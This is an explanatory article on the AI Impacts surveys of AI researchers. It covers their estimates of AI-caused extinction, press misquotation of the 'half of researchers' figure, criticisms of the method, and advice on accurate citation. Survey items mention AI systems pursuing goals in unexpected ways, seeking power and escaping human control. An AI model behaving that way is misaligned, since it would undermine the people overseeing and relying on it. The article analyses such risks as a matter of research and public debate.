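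These replies work well against the idea that respondents typed the wrong number, but less well against the possibility that people sincerely answer 5% and would also sincerely give a far lower number after thinking about lightning. Grace responds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than most people.

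She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI, and had presumably considered other small probabilities in doing so, did not give lower estimates. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought little about the subject. However, people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, which weakens this evidence.

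A comparison with superforecasters does not settle the matter. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study, also by Karger and colleagues, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' figure is fairly close to the 5% that ESPAI respondents gave for the next 100 years, particularly as the ESPAI question also counted disempowerment. The superforecasters' figure is about thirteen times lower than 5%, which is far less than a million-fold difference.

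Other surveys also found that researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a small but not negligible chance, or that a sizeable minority considered them plausible. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median estimate was a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though the survey defined the milestone differently. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in that survey's target population took part, so selective participation is a bigger worry than in the ESPAI.

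### Nearer dangers

Extinction was not what most concerned the respondents. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
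| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Every scenario on the list concerned at least 30% of respondents this much. The figure was 47% for near-full automation of labor that leaves most people economically powerless. Many respondents expected such automation to take much longer than thirty years, which may explain why the figure wasn't higher.

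Grace and colleagues caution that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which reason a respondent had. A respondent could therefore rate false information as more concerning than a runaway AI and still think the runaway AI would be far worse if it happened. Respondents could also worry about deepfakes without making a forecast, because deepfakes already existed in 2023.

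Most respondents (61%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Of the eleven traits respondents rated for the 2043 systems, only taking actions to gain power had a median rating below an even chance.

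Respondents disagreed about whether slower AI progress would be better. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster.

### Safety research

Support for research on reducing the risks of AI was much broader. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. (The original web report on the 2022 edition has 69%.)

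The rise after 2016 came entirely from people answering "much more", whose share went from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. The share choosing "more" was 35% in both years. The samples were small, at 167 and 263 people, but the overall rise of 19 points is about four times its standard error. AI Impacts reports that a third again chose "much more" in 2023. The two-point rise between 2022 and 2023 could easily be due to chance.

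The definition of safety research was broad, covering any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities. The examples included making machine learning easier to interpret, formally verifying software and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI, as well as long-term existential risks. Someone who worries only about unreliable medical software could therefore choose "much more". The answers are also relative to how much priority such research had at the time, so a steady 70% while the field was growing may indicate that people wanted a higher level each time.

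AI Impacts showed some respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system with slightly wrong goals may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The pattern was the same in 2022, when 27% considered it more valuable than other problems and 40% less valuable. Respondents could consistently hold these views if they think the danger is real but distant, or that nobody can usefully study it until more advanced systems exist.

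In 2023, 55% of respondents also attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They might have been thinking of robots that become conscious and rebel, which is not the risk Russell describes. A researcher can reject that scenario and still think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in some other way.

### An intelligence explosion

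An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress keeps accelerating. AI Impacts presented respondents with an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three editions, the median respondent gave the argument an "about even" chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

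| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

Most of the 2022 respondents (54%, the sum of the last three rows) thought the argument at least about as likely to be right as wrong. But only 33% thought it more likely right than wrong, while 46% thought it more likely wrong than right. Adding the remaining 21%, who thought the two about equally likely, to either group produces a majority.

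The answer of an even chance within about five years is consistent with the median estimates for a dramatic speed-up after HLMI, because it falls between them (20% within two years and 80% within thirty).

### Which claims about "half of researchers" are true

The answers about catastrophe support some claims that begin "half of AI researchers" but not others, depending on the probability, outcome and survey edition each claim cites.

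| Claim about half of the respondents | Evidence |
|---|---|
| They gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome | True in all three editions; the share was 58% in 2023 |
| They gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome | Nearly true in 2022 (48%), false in 2023 (38%) |
| They gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | In 2023, 51% for loss of control, 47% for AI advances in general and 41% for the next 100 years |
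| They thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not | False; the share was 3% in 2016 and 9% in 2022 |

Even the 51% may not be a true majority, because 661 answers give a margin of error of about four points either way. "About half" fairly describes the answers on loss of control and on AI advances in general, but only if the 10% figure is stated with it. Without that figure, readers would probably assume that half of researchers expect a catastrophe, when very few did.

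On each of the four questions in 2023, more than half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. This makes 5% a safer threshold to cite than a higher one.

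## How the surveys were received and quoted

The 2016 edition became widely known well before a journal published it. By 15 November 2017, six months after the preprint appeared, people had tweeted about it 4,708 times and news outlets had run 137 stories on it, according to NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017). The BBC, Newsweek, New Scientist, MIT Technology Review and The Economist covered Grace and colleagues' results. Altmetric, a company that ranks research by how much people mention it online, whether or not they quote it accurately, placed the paper sixteenth for the year.

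The next two editions brought more argument, much of it about the extinction questions that AI Impacts first asked in 2022.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In the public debate about AI in 2023, people often repeated a claim from the 2022 edition that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, in which Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, used the claim. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) repeated it in the New York Times that March, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark made the claim twice in TIME, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023).

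All three versions seem to go back to the same survey question, but each changes something.

| Version | Whose view | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | Half of the 162 people who answered it | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Human inability to control future advanced AI |
| Harris's talk | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | Human inability to control AI |
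| New York Times essay | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI systems |
| Tegmark's article | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | AI |

The New York Times essay describes the outcome most carefully, but it gets the number of people and the cause wrong. Over 700 people took the survey, but only 162 answered the question about losing control. The essay's wording is closer to the question about AI advances in general, but the median answer to that question was 5%, so fewer than half of those who answered it can have given 10% or more. The essay also describes the respondents as "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but the survey went to people with papers at two conferences, many of whom worked at universities.

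Objections followed within weeks. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and asked both publications for corrections. She cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out that only 81 people gave 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt also complained that "disempowerment" was vague and that the question had no time limit. In May, Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, calculated a 4% response rate for the question, but he divided the 162 answers by the number of people AI Impacts had contacted, including respondents who never saw the question.

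The critics have the weaker case on the number itself. Eighty-one out of 162 is exactly half, and the 2023 edition produced almost the same share (51%) from 661 people. When AI Impacts added a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, the answers were only slightly lower than those without a time limit. The critics were right about the wording, because the figure describes half of the respondents to one question rather than half of AI researchers, and extinction is only part of what the question covered.

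Sundin also made a better objection, that Harris and the others had picked the more frightening of two similar questions. They had also left out the question that covered good outcomes. In 2022, 110 of the 559 people who answered that question gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. Sundin joked that a headline could just as well have promised a 50% chance of paradise. That headline would also have been wrong, because his 50% includes outcomes that are merely good on balance, but he is right that reporting only the risk leaves out what respondents said about good outcomes.

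Both publications also paired the figure with a comparison. Harari and colleagues imagined boarding an aeroplane when half its engineers give it a 10% chance of crashing, and Tegmark imagined half of all astronomers giving an asteroid a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Sundin replied that nobody has built or even drawn the aeroplane, so the question is like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. His reply is weaker now because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but the comparisons were misleading for another reason. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from measurements and well-tested physics, while the survey respondents had no such method and most had given the subject little or moderate thought. The comparisons show why a 10% risk would matter if the estimate were sound, but they also make the estimate seem as reliable as an engineer's or an astronomer's.

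### The 2023 results in the press

When AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, the headlines were mostly about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American. The stories contained various errors, only some of which made the results seem more alarming.

IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) described 5% as the experts' "average estimate" of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, but 5% was the median. The mean, which is what most people understand by "average", was 16.2% for that question, more than three times as high.

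The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports an average probability as a share of respondents: "Nine percent expect extremely negative effects, including the extinction of humanity." Nine percent was the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. The share who expected such an outcome would also be 9% only if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%. The true share was probably well below 9%, because VentureBeat quotes the research team as saying that one in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of extinction.

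The Decoder made the same mistake when it reported that 52% of respondents expected positive effects. That figure is another mean probability, which is why it seems to contradict the share of respondents, 68%, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The Decoder also called the respondents conference "attendees", although AI Impacts had invited authors, some of whom had published in a journal.

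VentureBeat wrote near the top of its story that respondents saw "at least a 10% chance" of severe disempowerment or extinction. Further down, it correctly attributed roughly that view to about half of them, though it wrote "greater than 10%," a slip that also appears in the researchers' own paper. A reader who stopped early would have thought that respondents in general held this view, when about half did not.

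Later in 2024, TIME included Grace in a list of influential people in AI. According to the accompanying profile, *Katja Grace*, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of surpassing people at "almost every task" by 2027, ten years sooner than in the previous survey. The 2022 survey's date for a 10% chance was 2029, so the date had moved by two years, and the time between the survey and the forecast date had fallen from seven years to four. TIME may have attached the 13-year shift in the 50% date to the 10% date. The survey's milestone was also *every* task, which is harder to reach than "almost every task". The profile's opening says researchers all agree on the need to prioritise safety research, but 70% wanted it to have more priority than it had.

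Journalists also often misdate the surveys. Gizmodo placed the October survey in December. Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian book review *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, cited "a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers", using the preprint's year. These errors mattered little at first, but AI Impacts has since published an actual 2024 survey, with 1,580 respondents, and a reader who looks up the Guardian's figure could easily find the wrong survey.

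VentureBeat and The Decoder each reported both forecasts, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labor (FAOL), which makes them better than most of the articles in Adamczewski's small count. The abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper gives the two dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, in consecutive sentences, so anyone who read the abstract saw both.

In 2023, Weiss-Blatt wrote that it was no coincidence that the 2022 survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The paper's publication in one in October 2025 settles that complaint, and the same journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey. Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that journal publication is slow and costly, and that people want the results while they are new. Peer review gives some assurance that the team ran and analysed the surveys competently, but not that the respondents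 are right about 2047.

### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

People who know how to train a neural network aren't necessarily good at predicting how society will use it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". A commenter on Grace's post about the results, lilly, found it hard to believe that such a broad group were all experts.

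Grace and colleagues largely concede this, and point out that when forecasts differ as widely as these do, most of them must be wrong. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to lilly that nobody had presented the respondents as experts on risk. He thinks their inexperience complicates the results much more than the response rate does. In his view, typical machine learning researchers haven't thought seriously about the effects of AI, but find a range of bad outcomes plausible when asked. That seems the right way to interpret the extinction figures, which are good evidence that the people who build AI don't dismiss the danger but poor evidence of how large it is.

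Joshua Blake, another commenter there, noticed that the forecasts are hard to check because a task counts as feasible once a leading lab *could* get AI to do it, whether or not any lab tries. If AI writes a bestseller ten years before the forecast date, the forecast was too late. But if the date passes without one, a defender of the forecast can say that a lab could have done it but chose to work on other things. It is therefore much easier to prove that a forecast was too late than that it was too early, and a count of forecasts that proved too late should allow for that.

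### Guesses without a model

Dietterich objected to letting respondents give numbers without explaining them, and would rather see funding go to research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems.

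Grace defends the survey mainly by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway. She adds in the AI Impacts FAQ that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better, and that the right response to the survey's rough estimates is often "urgent more dedicated analysis" rather than action on the exact numbers. Dietterich agrees with her on that point, but they differ over whether the rough estimates are worth having in the meantime.

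Models have so far not done much to settle the dates. Grace and colleagues list the median years from several attempts to calculate when general or transformative AI will arrive:

| Model | Median year |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the computation done by brains and evolution ("biological anchors") | 2052 |
| Emulation of a whole human brain | 2064 |
| "Semi-informative priors", which draws on the record of other ambitious research goals | after 2100 |
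| Phase transitions | after 2100 |
| Number of insights still needed | after 3000 |

The listed forecasts based on judgement are much closer together than those based on models. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 2043, and two AI safety researchers gave 2040 and 2060. The surveys' HLMI forecasts fall in or near that range, but their FAOL forecasts are far outside it. The comparison is loose because the forecasts are about different events. People who forecast by judgement also read each other's estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But anyone who rejects the surveys for lacking a model still has to use judgement to choose between models that disagree by a thousand years.

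Van Erven's complaint about mechanisms is fair for the general extinction question, which leaves the cause open, but less fair to the survey as a whole. Another version of the question names loss of control as the cause, and the 2023 questionnaire also included Stuart Russell's argument and eleven specific scenarios, most of them about problems much nearer than extinction.

Dietterich had a further objection, that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. With that assumption, he said, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. The assumption does affect how to quote the answers. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever arriving, and an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance if it does, is giving that outcome a

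0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

chance overall. Journalists who leave out the condition therefore overstate the risk. But only the question with five outcomes had this condition. The direct questions about extinction did not, so a researcher who thought HLMI impossible could simply answer 0%, and the medians were still 5% and 10%. If most people had answered 0%, it would have been very hard to write an alarming headline about it.

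### Averaging answers that depend on the wording

Small changes in question wording move the forecast dates by decades, so averaging them may be a mistake. When an interviewer asked Grace whether such results deserved any attention, she answered that noisy data can still be good evidence "if you kind of average them all together or something". Weiss-Blatt quoted the exchange in Techdirt and commented, "Good evidence? Not really."

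Whether averaging helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose the best possible answer is *A* years, the wording pushes everyone's answer by *b* years, and person *i* is off by a further *eᵢ* years for reasons of their own. The average of *n* answers is then

*A* + *b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ*) / *n*.

Individual errors mostly cancel in a large sample if they are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The effect of the wording, *b*, does not depend on the number of respondents, so going from 738 to 2,778 did not reduce it.

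Averaging across two framings of a question helps only if they bias answers in opposite directions. In 2023 the horizon for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years in one framing, 34 in the other, and 24 when the two were combined. If the best answer was 25 years, the first framing was 8 years too short and the second 9 years too long, so the combined figure was closer than either framing alone. If the best answer was 10 years, both framings were too long, and the combined figure was worse than the first framing alone.

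Grace and colleagues don't really dispute this. They write that effects this large suggest that even the combined answers to any one question are not an accurate guide. Using several wordings at least lets readers see how much the answers depend on the wording.

The objection does not apply to every result, though. The medians for the risk questions stayed at 5% or 10%, and comparisons between editions use answers to the same wording.

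### Who pays for the surveys and who runs them

Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article also lists many connections between AI Impacts and people who worry about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the group's fiscal sponsor, receiving and holding money on its behalf. Several other funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Grace had worked at MIRI and has written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Weiss-Blatt compared the team's research on AI safety to an anti-vaccine activist's research on vaccines.

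Grace's reply that she has little incentive to please funders is only about funding. On the question of belief, she told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. She doubted that she could satisfy critics who object to effective altruists as such.

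The vaccine comparison doesn't work well, because the survey reports what other people answered and anyone can check the reporting. Weiss-Blatt checked it herself, using the anonymised answers that AI Impacts had published. The team has also published results that don't suit an alarmist, including the much later date for FAOL in the 2023 survey and a fall that year in the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

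Open data helps less with a slant in the choice of questions. Dietterich liked some of them but thought the focus was on "How much should we worry?", and he has a point. By 2023 AI Impacts had three direct questions about extinction, while extremely good outcomes appeared only as one of five options in a question that asked every respondent to divide 100% among them. A team with other interests might have asked how likely AI is to cure most diseases, which would have given journalists a hopeful number to quote as well. Grace told Scientific American that the subject deserves at least one survey, which is reasonable, but the results still depend on what its designers chose to ask.

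### How to quote a result

In the discussion under Grace's post, lilly admitted to citing results like these and said that a citation can persuade readers who are unlikely to check it. Christiano replied that it is dishonest to cite work that you don't think provides evidence. Blake thought the survey was about as good as anyone could reasonably expect, and advised using both HLMI and FAOL, giving intervals instead of medians, and making clear that the source is a survey of experts who may be biased, since people who go into AI research tend to think AI is promising.

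Five details prevent nearly all of the errors described above:

1. **Edition.** Give the month and year in which people answered. When comparing editions, give the change in the forecast year and the change in the horizon.
2. **Exact question.** Say whether a date is for every task or every occupation, and whether a risk is of extinction alone or includes disempowerment. Keep any condition, such as "if HLMI is built".
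3. **Number answering.** Use the count for that question, not for the whole survey, and write "respondents" instead of "AI researchers".
4. **Framing.** If another version of the question produced a very different answer, give both.
5. **Spread.** Say whether the figure is a median, a mean or a share of people, and add a range.

A full summary of the dates might read: "In October 2023, 1,714 AI researchers forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 50% date was 2040 or 2057, depending on how the question was framed. Another 774 researchers forecast the automation of every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116."

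In October 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and 47% of them gave at least 10%.

A headline could read "even odds of AI beating humans at every task by 2047, or every job by 2116." This is only a few words longer than the usual version, and it shows that the forecast depends on which question was asked.
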